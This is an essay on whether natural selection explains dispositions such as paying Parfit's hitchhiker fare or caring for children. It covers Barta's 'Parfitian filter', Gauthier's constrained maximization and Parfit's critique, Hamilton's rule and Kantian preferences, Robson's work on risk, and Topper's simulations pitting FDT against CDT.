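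Silas Barta starts from a simplified version of Parfit's hitchhiker. Omega, which predicts perfectly, finds a woman dying in the desert and rescues her only if it predicts that she will pay it one cent once she has recovered. The two never speak, so she makes no promise. Every hitchhiker who wakes up safe will therefore pay, even though paying brings her no further benefit. Barta calls a situation like this a Parfitian filter, because the only minds that get through it are those willing to pay for a benefit they already have.

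He thinks natural selection works in the same way, and his main example is parental care. Raising children requires sacrifice, and people who weren't inclined to do it left few surviving descendants. Anyone now deciding whether to look after a child comes from a long line of people who looked after theirs. In this analogy, Omega is selection and the hitchhiker is the mind that genes pass on imperfectly from one generation to the next.

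A commenter doubted the comparison because Omega examines a particular hitchhiker, rescues her and collects payment from her, whereas nobody examines a parent before she is conceived, and the child she supports never gave her anything. Barta replied that the parties needn't stay the same and that a mindless process could fill Omega's role. That reply works if the hitchhiker is a whole line of descent, which gains from a habit of caring for the young, but it works less well for one parent in the line, who already exists and has already received whatever care her own parents gave her.

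### Two explanations of one payment

Barta compares two theories of why the survivor pays. In theory 1a, her utility function gives positive weight to Omega's benefits as well as her own, and she would rather Omega had the cent. In theory 1b, she values only her own benefits, but she can use only decision rules that get through the filter.

He applies the same two theories to prisoners who won't betray an accomplice and to parents, who either value their children's welfare or value only their own and follow a rule that survived selection. He insists that he isn't belittling anyone's love. On theory 1b, the love is a real feeling, but it is part of how the parent chooses and doesn't show what the parent ultimately values.

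The inherited rule has to give weight to links that aren't causal. Barta draws here on *Good and Real* by Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent-box problem. Choosing an act can be linked to achieving a goal even when the act doesn't cause it, as paying is linked to having been rescued. A person who acts on such a link can't cite any future benefit as her reason. Barta thinks this may explain the results of some experiments that Joshua Greene discusses in his dissertation on morality. When people were given moral dilemmas without the usual bad consequences, many kept insisting that the act was wrong but couldn't explain why. Greene concluded that people rely too heavily on poor intuitions. Barta suggests that the intuition is how it feels to follow a rule that selection favoured long before anyone could examine it.

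Barta prefers theory 1b because it is more parsimonious. Theory 1a assumes that the survivor values one more thing for its own sake. Theory 1b assumes a limit on her decision rule, but Barta argues that this is not an extra assumption, because anyone who accepts the story already accepts that only people who pay survive.

The argument doesn't succeed as it stands. Both theories place the same limit on how survivors act, but survivors could act that way because of their values or their decision rule. A selfish follower of CDT would die in the desert, but one who wanted Omega to have its cent would be rescued. Theory 1b therefore has to add an unusual rule, just as theory 1a adds an unusual value. Nobody can tell which addition is smaller until someone states the rule.

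Barta's argument is stronger when he considers many cases together. A supporter of theory 1a needs a separate value to explain each of the reasons people repay rescuers, keep promises, raise children and protect accomplices, and the list begins to look ad hoc. Theory 1b might cover all these cases with a single rule. But when a commenter pressed him about parents, Barta granted that a general tendency to act on such links is probably not the same mechanism that makes people look after children. If different cases involve different mechanisms, theory 1b also needs a list, and it loses some or all of its advantage in simplicity.

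### Honour, children and cheats

A commenter called Perplexed wanted to keep the ordinary decision rule and put the effects of selection into the utility function. On this account, selection made people bad at lying, fairly good at reading faces, and averse to breaking their word. The hitchhiker promises to pay, the driver judges that the promise is probably sincere, and the hitchhiker pays because breaking her promise would bother her more than paying the fare. Likewise, parents look after their children because they care what happens to them.

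Barta replied that his hitchhiker makes no promise, so Perplexed would have to say she values a promise that nobody received. He added that a person's actions don't reveal a unique utility function. Someone who reaches for an apple instead of an orange may prefer apples, or may like both equally and think she is more likely to get the apple. Perplexed dismissed the silent hitchhiker as unrealistic. That seems fair, since Barta's claim is about how humans came to have their moral feelings, and their ancestors mostly dealt with people they could talk to. Barta's point about apples is correct, but it supports theory 1b no more than theory 1a.

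Another commenter asked why we should avoid assuming that parents value their children, when a mind that valued them would obviously have had an evolutionary advantage. Barta answered that the advantage comes from the behaviour, whatever produces it. He also had to explain the first animal that cared for its young, since its own parents had not cared for it and it had no past benefit to reciprocate. He attributed its behaviour to a random change in its psychology, and said that later generations would care for their young from the same impulse. This concession damages theory 1b, because the first such parent is most naturally described as having come to care about its young, and if its descendants inherited the same impulse, they care about their young too.

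A different objection was that selection also favours cheats. Whenever one organism develops a signal, the commenter said, another learns to fake it, and an organism that merely fools Omega does better than one that pays. How much better depends on the fare. Let the rescue be worth R and the fare c, and suppose that an honest hitchhiker gets through the filter with probability a and a faker with probability f. Faking is the better strategy when fR > a(R − c), or

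f / a > 1 − c / R.

If the fare is one cent, faking is worthwhile only if the faker is almost exactly as convincing as an honest person. If the fare is a fifth of what the rescue is worth, she need only be more than 80% as convincing.

Barta came closest to answering this objection in his replies to other readers. He told Perplexed that Parfitian filters themselves make lying difficult, because people treat poor liars better. He also said that paying would still be best if Omega were right only 90% or 60% of the time. This is true if the fare is low and Omega judges everyone with equal accuracy, but it judges successful cheats less accurately. The objection has less force against his main example, because selection acts on whether a parent actually feeds her children.

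Another reader complained that Barta never named a decision rule that would survive. Barta replied that he had described a class of them, the rules that give weight to links like the one between paying and having been rescued. He didn't want to narrow the class, because all that matters is whether the hitchhiker pays. She might pay because she feels bound by honour or gratitude, fears hellfire, or likes giving money to beings such as Omega. The reader found this close to a tautology, since a filter by definition removes minds that give such links no weight.

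It also undermines the contrast between Barta's two theories. Someone who pays because she likes giving Omega money is the kind of survivor that theory 1a describes. If she counts as having a filtered decision rule, theory 1b is no longer a rival to theory 1a. If she doesn't, Barta still has to explain what rule the other survivors follow. Like Prometheus's test, his filter selects people by what they would do and reveals little about how they would decide to do it.

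Suppose, though, that selection did give people a distinctive rule. Barta concludes from this that it is too strict to demand that every decision cause some future benefit, and that people should count non-causal links equally with causal ones. An account of where moral feelings came from can't support this advice without a further principle about when it is rational to act on a disposition. The philosopher David Gauthier had already defended such a principle, for reasons unrelated to Omega.

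### Constrained maximization

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tries to show that morality is a rational constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. Economists identify rationality with maximizing one's own utility, which makes a constraint on maximizing look irrational. In response, Gauthier considers situations like the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does worse if each person maximizes directly, and contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always performs the act with the highest expected utility for herself. A constrained maximizer keeps mutually beneficial agreements, even when breaking them would be better for her, as long as she expects the other party to keep them too.

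Parfit pointed out that an agent would do better still by seeming trustworthy and breaking agreements in secret. Gauthier replied that people are too "translucent" for this, because they can't always hide what they intend. Whether constraint benefits an agent then depends on how often people judge one another's intentions correctly.

A worked example shows how. Suppose that pairs of prisoners, drawn at random from a large population, agree to stay silent, and that a fraction r of the population are constrained maximizers. When two constrained maximizers meet, they recognize each other with probability p and both stay silent. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, she mistakes the other for one of her own kind with probability q, and stays silent while the other confesses. In every other case both confess. As before, each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both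 confess, while a lone confessor goes free and the other serves ten. The expected sentences in years are

constrained: 5 − 4pr + 5q(1 − r)
straightforward: 5 − 5qr.

The constrained maximizer serves less time on average if 4pr > 5q. The table gives some cases in which constrained maximizers recognize each other 80% of the time.

| Constrained share of the population | Chance that a straightforward maximizer fools a constrained one | Constrained maximizer's expected sentence | Straightforward maximizer's expected sentence |
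|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 3.9 years | 4.5 years |
| 50% | 40% | 4.4 years | 4.0 years |
| 20% | 20% | 5.16 years | 4.8 years |

With the detection rates in the first row, constraint is advantageous once constrained maximizers make up more than about 31% of the population. If cheats became so skilled that q equalled p, that share, r, would have to exceed 1.25, which is impossible. Gauthier's argument is therefore vulnerable to the same arms race as Barta's.

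Gauthier infers that, under favourable conditions, it is rational to become a constrained maximizer. He then infers that someone who has become one acts rationally when she keeps her agreements. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in these two steps and notes that Gauthier believed he had justified compliance with morality from instrumental rationality alone. The argument depends mostly on the second step, because when the time comes to keep an agreement, keeping it may be worse for her than breaking it.

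Heath (1996) observes in *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* that Gauthier doesn't specify how self-interested agents would come to constrain their own later choices. Selection is one possible mechanism, since it can produce people with a disposition they never decided to acquire. Barta and Gauthier might seem to complete each other's arguments, because selection would explain why people have the disposition and Gauthier's principle would explain why they should act on it.

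### Rational irrationality

Parfit attacks the principle with a story based on Thomas Schelling's work. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. Giving in is also dangerous, because the robber may then kill the whole family to stop them from identifying him. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. He tells the robber that he loves his children and would like them killed, and that torture is agony and should continue. Threats can no longer influence him, so the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and taking an antidote while the robber is still in the house would be irrational. Yet the man's actions under the drug are crazy, so Parfit calls this a case of rational irrationality.

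Gauthier objected that the crazy behaviour is rational because it helps to convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) removes this benefit by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing. Gauthier's principle still implies that it is rational, because it comes from a state that is in the man's interests, and Parfit finds this conclusion very hard to believe.

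In another of Parfit's cases, two people who can't deceive each other share a desert island. One of them makes himself into someone who always carries out his threats, and forces the other into slavery by threatening to blow up the island. The slave escapes by making himself into someone who always ignores threats. One day the former master forgets about this change and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, and both die.

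Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later revised his view, and Parfit considers three versions of the principle. It might be rational to act on a disposition if

Any of three conditions may hold: the agent acquired the decision rule because they reasonably believed that doing so would make their life go better, they have reason to believe that acquiring it did make their life go better, or they have reason to believe that having it is making their life go better now.

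Version B seems to let the islander hand over the coconut, because a disposition that is about to kill him has turned out badly. Parfit then supposes that the same disposition saved the islander's life earlier. Acquiring it has made his life go better on the whole, so version B again makes it rational to refuse, even if a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Version C avoids this result, but it no longer supports keeping every promise. Being trustworthy helps a person while she is negotiating an agreement, but once she has what she wanted, she may do better by losing the disposition just long enough to cheat.

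Parfit's hitchhiker is in this position when she reaches the city. Her willingness to pay got her out of the desert, but on version C that no longer counts. An inherited disposition is even harder for Gauthier to defend. Version A doesn't cover it, because nobody acquired it because of a reasonable belief. Version C counts only what it does for the person who has it now, not what it did for her ancestors. Someone could stretch version B to cover it by counting her existence as one of its benefits, but version B also makes it rational to die over a coconut.

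Parfit grants that loyalty to a commitment has some appeal in the case of promises. Gauthier also argued, in a discussion of nuclear deterrence, that nobody can consistently accept a policy and condemn the acts it requires, so if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is rational to retaliate. David Lewis accepted that forming the intention could be rational but denied that it followed that retaliating would be. Parfit adds that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that any harmful acts it leads to are side effects. Gauthier also complained that on the standard view it could be a curse to be rational, much as Yudkowsky and Soares complain that followers of CDT seldom get out of the desert. Parfit answers that someone could also reward people for reasoning badly about matters of fact, and nobody would conclude that their reasoning was good.

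Gauthier also argued that people would be better off if they accepted his view of rationality instead of the self-interest theory, so the self-interest theory itself favours the change. Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection. If the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's view is false, because the two conflict. If it is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it recommends. Gauthier later dropped the self-interest theory from the argument. Parfit thinks he would then have to assume that a belief about rationality is true whenever holding it is in one's interests. Gauthier rejects that assumption. He imagines a demon who rewards people for false beliefs about rationality, and agrees that the beliefs would still be false.

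Natural selection could have the same effect as the demon. If people who thought it rational to repay a rescuer left more descendants, the belief could spread whether or not it was true.

### From survival to justification

Parfit notes that selection would favour people's special concern for their own futures, since animals without it would be more likely to die before reproducing. He holds that such an evolutionary explanation of an attitude generally neither supports nor undermines the claim that the attitude is justified. He makes an exception when someone argues that an attitude must be justified because everybody has it. The evolutionary explanation defeats this argument, because everybody would have the attitude even if it were unjustified.

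If Parfit is right, explaining how selection made the hitchhiker willing to pay is not enough to show that she is wrong to pay, and Barta cannot treat the fact that so many people feel they should pay as evidence that they should.

Drescher suggests a way to make the explanation less neutral. In a passage that Barta quotes, he suspects that selection favoured minds that act on causal and non-causal links alike because it is correct to treat both as links between means and ends. If so, the survival of the rule would be evidence for it. People rightly trust their eyesight for a similar reason, since seeing a cliff helps an animal only if the cliff is there. But a hitchhiker's willingness to pay would get her rescued even if she had no reason to pay once she was safe, so its success doesn't depend on any claim about her reasons being true. Street's argument about evolved values has the same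 form.

A defender of the inherited rule might instead lower the standard. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, ask why a theory of rationality has to handle science-fiction cases, when one that works across realistic life events might be good enough. They are replying to Parfit's views on personal identity, but one could raise the same doubt about his examples involving drugs and bombs. A habit that usually serves people well is worth something. But ordinary life also includes lenders whom the borrower will never meet again and promises to people who have since died, and these cases raise the question of whether to pay just as sharply as the Omega cases do.

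Even if Gauthier's principle were true, it would apply only to dispositions that benefit the person who has them, and selection doesn't guarantee this benefit. Selection favours whatever leaves more copies of the genes responsible. An engineer who wanted to build agents that prosper could take a disposition's survival as some evidence in its favour, if the new agents would live much as the old ones did. Survival is weaker evidence that the disposition benefits any particular agent.

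Barta's own theory of parents shows the difficulty. If a mother values only benefits to herself, years of caring for her children may be a heavy loss by her own standards, and all she gets in return is a life she already has. To call her care rational, Barta would need to show that the mother should act on a rule that now works against everything she values. FDT could supply such an argument only if her choice were the output of the same procedure her parents used, and the survival of the rule doesn't establish that. If she does value her children's welfare, caring for them gets her something she wants, and any of the ordinary decision rules can recommend it.

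## What natural selection builds into agents

A mother might look after her children because she wants them to do well, because she follows an inherited rule that gives weight to what her own parents did, or because she is mistaken about what she gives up to do so. Natural selection could have produced any of these minds, since it acts on what she does and only indirectly on why she does it. Biologists and economists have modelled which behaviour selection favours, and some of their formulas match those of EDT and CDT term for term. Philosophers disagree about what this match implies about an agent's beliefs, utility function and decision rule.

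### When like meets like

Suppose organisms meet in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma in which the payoffs are offspring. Two cooperators have 2 offspring each, and two defectors have 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector has 3 and the cooperator has none. Each organism always cooperates or always defects, and it inherits this strategy from its parent.

Let p be the share of cooperators in the population. If organisms meet at random, each has a probability p of meeting a cooperator, whatever its own type. A cooperator then expects 2p offspring, and a defector expects 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Defectors average one more offspring than cooperators whatever p is, so cooperation dies out.

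But organisms often don't meet at random. Relatives may live near one another, for example. Suppose that with probability r an organism meets one of its own type, and otherwise it meets a random member of the population. Its chance of meeting a cooperator now depends on what it is:

P(meets C | is C) = r + (1 − r)p
P(meets C | is D) = (1 − r)p.

The expected numbers of offspring are

cooperator: 2[r + (1 − r)p] = 2r + 2(1 − r)p
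defector: 1 + 2(1 − r)p.

The difference is 2r − 1. Cooperation therefore spreads when r is greater than 1/2, however rare cooperators are to begin with.

Skyrms pointed out in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994) that this kind of calculation has the same form as Jeffrey's expected utility. When organisms meet at random, one weights the payoffs by the same probabilities for both types, as Savage did for acts. When they don't, the probabilities must be conditional on the organism's own strategy, just as EDT's are conditional on the agent's act.

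Biologists usually reach the result by another route. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton proposed that a gene for helping others spreads if rb > c, where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r measures how closely they are related. In the game above, an organism that cooperates has 1 fewer offspring and its partner has 2 more, whatever the partner does. So c = 1 and b = 2, and Hamilton's rule again requires r to be greater than 1/2.

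The agreement is no accident. In *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (2002), Skyrms derives the rule from Jeffrey's formula. If costs and benefits simply add up, cooperators do better than defectors when

[P(meets C | is C) − P(meets C | is D)] × b > c,

and the bracket is equal to r. Hamilton used the same game in 1971, with one extra offspring in every outcome. He found that full siblings, for whom r is 1/2, have exactly no incentive to let each other down.

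Hamilton also stressed that altruists can meet one another more often than they would by chance without being relatives. A gene might make its bearers both cooperative and drawn to the same habitat. This would be a biological version of the smoking lesion problem, since one gene would cause both the cooperation and the meetings with other cooperators. FDT tells an agent to ignore correlations of this sort when deciding how to act, but they count fully towards a gene's spread.

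Selection can favour cooperation without building agents that follow EDT. The probabilities in the fitness formula are frequencies in a population, and an organism can cooperate without having any beliefs about them. Skyrms says the real players are the strategies, which persist while individuals come and go. An organism that reasoned by EDT might not even cooperate. Suppose she can tell that she likes damp ground, and knows that this is why her neighbours are cooperative. Her own choice would then give her no further evidence about them, and by the reasoning of the tickle defence she would defect, breaking a correlation that hard-wired organisms could maintain.

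### Caring about relatives

Biologists often predict behaviour by asking what a rational individual would do if it wanted to maximize its fitness. The philosopher Elliott Sober named this the heuristic of personification, and in 1998 he used the prisoner's dilemma to argue against it. Defecting gives an individual more offspring whatever its partner does, so a rational individual would defect. But when r is greater than 1/2, cooperation evolves and the heuristic's prediction is wrong.

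The objection assumes that a rational individual always picks an act that is better in every state. Sober knew that Newcomb's problem had made this principle controversial, and he stated his conclusion conditionally. Someone who thinks rational individuals follow EDT can reject the principle and keep the heuristic.

The philosopher Johannes Martens has shown how to keep both by changing the payoffs. On his account, an organism behaves like a rational agent of Savage's kind if it counts payoffs in inclusive fitness, meaning its effects on its own reproduction plus its effects on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness (r). A simple way to do this is to add r times the partner's payoff to the organism's own. The table shows the resulting payoffs for the game above, with r at 0.6.

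| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 | 0 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Defect | 3 + 0.6 × 0 = 3.0 | 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.2 in both columns, so an agent who follows CDT with these utilities cooperates. She doesn't need to know that her choice is correlated with her partner's, because r no longer appears in her probabilities and is instead the weight she gives to her partner's welfare.

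The table overcounts because it credits her with offspring that her partner would have had anyway. Okasha and Martens (2016) explain in *Hamilton’s Rule, Inclusive Fitness Maximization, and the Goal of Individual Behaviour* that this doesn't affect the comparison between her acts, because the surplus is the same whichever she chooses.

In *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory*, Martens connects two ways of counting offspring to the dispute between decision theories. The "direct fitness" method counts all the offspring an organism has, including those it owes to help from others. Inclusive fitness counts the offspring that an organism's own behaviour causes it and its relatives to have. The two methods are mathematically equivalent, and most biologists think they describe the same causal process. Martens argues that only inclusive fitness separates the causes properly, and that it resembles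 causal decision theory in structure.

Both kinds of agent cooperate in this game, so the game alone can't show whether selection changed the rule or the utilities. Parental care is more revealing. A selfish follower of EDT has a reason to cooperate with her sister, because her cooperation is evidence that her sister will cooperate too. A newborn does nothing for her in return, so she has no such reason to feed her child. Selection could get parents to feed their children by changing what the parents want, without any unusual decision rule.

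### When benefits do not add up

The simple translation into inclusive fitness assumes that helping lowers the helper's fitness by one fixed amount and raises the partner's by another, whoever the partner is. Skyrms gives an example in which this assumption fails. Two defectors get 2 each and two cooperators get 3 each, but when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 7 and the cooperator gets 1. The players are clones and always meet their own type, so cooperators get 3, defectors get 2, and cooperation spreads.

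Since r is 1 between clones, the recipe used in the table above adds the partner's whole payoff to the agent's own. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 and mutual defection 4, while each member of a mixed pair gets 8. An agent with these utilities would want to do the opposite of whatever her partner did, so the recipe would predict a lasting mixture of cooperators and defectors. According to Skyrms, the mistake is to multiply r by the payoffs themselves, when Hamilton's correction should multiply it by the differences between them.

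Okasha and Martens studied the general problem by adding a term d to the payoffs of two cooperators who meet. If d is positive, cooperators achieve more together than the sum of their separate efforts, and if it is negative they achieve less. In the game from the table, with r still at 0.6, a d of −0.3 gives two cooperators 1.7 offspring each. A cooperator then expects 1.02 + 0.68p offspring and a defector expects 1 + 0.8p. Cooperators do better while they are rare and worse once they are common, and the population settles where p is 1/6. But if two rational agents maximized inclusive fitness as in the table, each would cooperate with a probability of 5/12, which is 2.5 times the share of cooperators in the population.

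Hamilton's rule holds whether or not payoffs are additive if its costs and benefits are redefined as averages over the population. Okasha and Martens point out that this doesn't justify treating evolved organisms as rational agents, because the new costs and benefits change as cooperators become more or less common. An agent whose goal shifted with every change in the population wouldn't have a goal in any useful sense.

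They found that another formula does work, which the biologist Alan Grafen had suggested in 1979. Let V(i, j) be the payoff from doing i when one's partner does j. The agent's utility is then

U(i, j) = r × V(i, i) + (1 − r) × V(i, j).

The agent's utility function gives weight r to the payoff she would get if her partner did the same as she does, and weight 1 − r to the payoff she gets from what her partner actually does. In the example, two agents with this utility function would each cooperate with probability 1/6, which matches the share of cooperators at which evolution stops. The formula also gives the right answer for the clones, for whom r is 1. Cooperating is then worth 3 and defecting 2, whatever the partner does.

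This success is limited to a simple model in which organisms reproduce asexually, meet one partner and keep the same r as the population evolves. Paternotte's *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (2020) applies the method of Okasha and Martens more widely and concludes that there is probably no single function that organisms generally act as if they were maximizing. Lehmann and Rousset's *When Do Individuals Maximize Their Inclusive Fitness?* (2020) points out that the inclusive fitness that selection acts on belongs to all the bearers of a gene and depends on events in earlier generations, which no individual controls. But it also finds that, to a first approximation, individuals appear to maximize their own inclusive fitness when selection is weak. Martens himself questions in *Inclusive Fitness as a Measure of Biological Utility* whether inclusive fitness can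 serve as a utility function.

### Kantian preferences

Economists also arrived at Grafen's formula, by assuming that people choose rationally and asking which preferences would survive. Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull considered people who give some weight to their own payoff and some to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. They called such a person *Homo moralis* because the second consideration resembles Kant's test of whether one could will one's own principle as a universal law. The weight on this consideration is the Kantian coefficient, κ. With one partner, the utility function is Grafen's formula with κ in place of r.

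In the original prisoner's dilemma, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 2 to such a person, and defecting is worth κ × 1 + (1 − κ) × 3, or 3 − 2κ. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 2κ and defecting is worth 1. She cooperates in both cases if κ is greater than 1/2.

In *Evolution of semi-Kantian preferences in two-player assortative interactions*, Alger and Lehmann (2023) modelled how κ evolves in a population of infinitely many groups of two. The members of each group interact and produce young. Some of the young stay and others migrate, and the young then compete for the places of adults that have died. Alger and Lehmann looked for values of κ that a population would evolve towards by small steps and that no mutant could then displace.

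How Kantian players evolve to be (κ) depends on whether they can observe each other's preferences and adjust their own in response. If they can't observe them, κ tends to evolve to equal their relatedness. If they can observe but not adjust, κ evolves to a value that depends on how the population lives and on the kind of interaction. If they can do both, they become fully Kantian (κ = 1) with partners of their own type, and with others they use the coefficient that would be stable in a population without family structure.

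Kantian preferences are hard to classify as a change to the utility function alone. Someone who has them considers what would happen if her partner made the same choice, as a follower of FDT does with her twin. A selfish follower of EDT would get the same figures if she thought there was a probability r that her partner would copy her choice. But someone with Kantian preferences needn't believe this, and may count the imaginary case in which her partner cooperates even when she is certain that he will defect. So the models support the view that selection can make people behave as though their choices were linked to other people's, but not the stronger view that it gave them a decision rule which tracks such links.

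### Utility as inherited information

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people also want sugar, warmth and the respect of their neighbours. The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels proposed an explanation in 2006. An organism that wanted only descendants, and fully understood how its acts affected their number, would need no other desires. Real organisms don't understand this, and one lifetime is too short to learn it. But over many generations their ancestors in effect tested which acts left more descendants, and selection could preserve the results as desires.

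Suppose that eating honey gives an animal 0.5 extra offspring on average, but she estimates the benefit at only 0.1. Bees guard the honey, and their stings reduce her expected number of offspring by 0.3. If she cared only about offspring and relied on her own estimate, she would leave the honey alone. If she also has a taste for honey that she values as much as 0.4 offspring, she values the honey at 0.5 in total and takes it.

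A fixed habit of taking honey would serve the animal worse than a taste for it. With the taste, she can still stay away on a day when she sees that the swarm is large and the harm from stings would be 0.8. She knows more about today's bees than her ancestors could, and the taste makes up for what she doesn't know about honey. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection attaches utility to intermediate things, such as food, because agents have to combine their own information with information they can't work out for themselves. They use the same idea to explain why an attractive option that a person turns down can still affect how much she values what she chose.

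The taste makes the animal overvalue honey if she later learns what it is really worth. With the correct estimate of 0.5 and a taste that adds another 0.4, she values honey at 0.9 and will accept stings that do her 0.8 of harm. The same fact now counts twice, once as something she believes and once as something she wants. Conditionalizing on new evidence can revise her beliefs but not her tastes.

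This complicates Hanson's division between priors, which concern the world, and utility functions, which concern the agent. If Samuelson and Swinkels are right, some human desires encode old information about the world. Under Hanson's division, a person could keep an inherited taste for honey after learning why her ancestors had it. She may well be right to keep it if she now enjoys honey for its own sake. But if she wants it only because she assumes it is good for her, she should check whether it is.

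Selection could also work through an agent's picture of her situation. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) starts from the observation that an agent's internal representation of a choice's payoffs need not match the real ones. An agent may choose rationally by her own representation and look irrational to an observer who sees only the external rewards. Selfish reasoning from a distorted picture can then produce cooperation. For example, someone in the prisoner's dilemma who thought she would get only 1 offspring from exploiting a cooperator, and none from mutual defection, would have no reason to defect. The paper calls such distortions delusions, but it draws on experiments showing that the rewards people experience differ from the rewards they receive, and a difference in how rewarding something feels could equally well be a difference in utility as a false belief.

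### Shared and individual risk

In all these models, agents still maximize expected utility, but a result about risk suggests that natural selection might favor agents that don't. The economist Arthur Robson published the central argument in 1996, and it depends on whether the members of a population share the same risk or each face a separate one.

In a simple model, asexual organisms reproduce once and die. The safe type leaves a steady average of 2.2 offspring. The risky type has an even chance of leaving 1 or 4, an average of 2.5.

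If chance affects each risky organism independently, perhaps through encounters with predators, then in a large population about half leave 1 offspring and half leave 4. Their numbers grow by a factor of 2.5 each generation, and they soon outnumber the safe type. After ten generations, one risky organism has about 9,500 descendants on average, and one safe organism has about 2,700.

If the risk comes from the weather, every risky organism leaves 1 offspring in a dry year and 4 in a wet one. One year of each multiplies their numbers by 1 × 4 = 4, so the relevant figure is now the geometric mean, √(1 × 4) = 2, which is less than the safe type's 2.2. With five dry years in ten, a risky organism has 1,024 descendants. The average over all possible ten-year runs of weather is still about 9,500, but a few very lucky runs account for most of it. The risky type has about a 38% chance of being ahead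 of the safe type after ten generations and about a 10% chance after a hundred.

Selection therefore favours organisms that prefer the individual gamble to the safe option, and the safe option to the shared gamble. Yet the two gambles give each organism the same chances of having 1 or 4 offspring, so an agent who maximizes expected utility, and whose utility depends only on her number of offspring, must rank them equally. For this reason, Okasha (2011) argues in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk* that evolution is most closely linked to theories of "non-expected" utility, which give up some of the standard assumptions about how to combine probabilities and payoffs.

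One reply is to keep expected utility and change what the agent values. In 1999 Grafen argued that organisms maximize their expected reproductive success relative to the rest of the population, and the economist Philip Curry reached a related conclusion about preferences in 2001. Four offspring are worth less in a year when every other organism also has four, because the organism's share of the next generation hasn't grown.

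In the example, a rare organism that takes the shared gamble in a population that always plays safe has either 1/2.2 or 4/2.2 times the average number of offspring, for an expected value of about 1.14. Organisms that gamble occasionally can therefore spread. Members of the best type randomize privately and play safe about 69% of the time. They average 1.83 offspring in a dry year and 2.75 in a wet one, with a geometric mean of about 2.25, compared with 2.2 for the safe type. In a population of this type, an organism that plays safe has 1.2 times the average number of offspring in a dry year and 0.8 times in a wet one, while an organism that gambles has about 0.55 and 1.45 times the average. Both options have an expected value of exactly 1, so an agent who maximized expected relative success would have no reason to prefer either.

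The reply succeeds, but it makes utility depend on how other people fare and on what most of them do. A theorist can say either that selection gave people an unusual attitude to probability or that it gave them a concern for relative standing. Neither description makes risky choices depend on predictions or on an agent's own origins, so Robson's result bears on whether selection supports expected utility, and much less on the dispute between CDT, EDT and FDT.

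### Decision theories in competition

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested that dispute more directly by making the theories compete. Simulated agents play a game many times and accumulate their earnings. At the end of each generation, the program copies 1% of the agents, favouring high earners, removes another 1%, favouring low earners, and assigns a random type to 0.1% of the population. Followers of FDT compete mainly with followers of CDT. Topper left out EDT because of its problems and unpopularity.

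In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating pairs earn 7 each and defecting pairs 4 each, while a lone defector earns 10 and leaves the cooperator with 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT followers, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect. The defectors stand in for CDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal that identifies the opponent's type correctly 90% of the time. FDT followers work out that they should cooperate with an opponent who appears to follow FDT and defect otherwise. In the first generation they earn 6.8 on average, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators, and they then take over the population.

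They also did well in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was accurate 60% of the time or less, they never cooperated and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually won.

Topper then gave the defectors a large initial majority. Followers of FDT still took over, but only because random mutation kept adding to their numbers until the two groups were about equal and cooperation began. Without mutation, the defectors kept their majority of about nine to one. It is unclear why cooperation started so late. Topper's formula, with the payoffs and signal of the first run, implies that followers of FDT should cooperate with agents that appear to follow FDT too once they make up about 7% of a population otherwise made up of defectors, and should outscore the defectors from then on without help from mutation.

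The signal matters more to the result than the theory does. An agent who had never heard of FDT, but cooperated whenever the signal showed that the other player was of her own type, would earn just as much. The program also includes no agents that fake the signal. An agent that always defected but gave off the same signals as a follower of FDT would average 9.4 in a population of FDT agents who still trusted the signal, earning 10 nine times out of ten and 4 otherwise. The FDT agents would average only 6.7 with one another. Topper's claim that FDT is invulnerable to invasion therefore holds only against the types that the program allows.

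The second game is the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. The smaller box holds 1,000, the larger one holds 10,000 if the predictor fills it, and the predictor is right 99% of the time. FDT agents earn 9,910 on average and CDT agents earn 1,100. FDT spreads quickly and comes to dominate within 200 generations even when the population starts with only CDT agents, because mutation introduces the first FDT agents. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT quickly dominated three of the six runs.

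Followers of EDT also take both boxes here, so they would have earned the same 1,100. The simulation confirms that agents who leave the 1,000 behind get richer when a reliable predictor rewards people for doing so, which causal theorists have never denied. Topper hopes an evolutionary test will settle the matter without philosophical argument, but the program assigns offspring by average earnings over all encounters, including those in which the predictor left the larger box empty. It therefore measures success from the prior, and the dispute was about whether an agent should choose from the prior.

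In the last game, each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, aiming for two-thirds of the average guess. Closer guesses earn more. A third of the 10,000 players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. In the first round the CDT players guess 23.68 and the FDT players guess 21.05, which is two-thirds of the average. Over time the population settles at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT, and it reaches the same proportions when Topper starts with 80% CDT.

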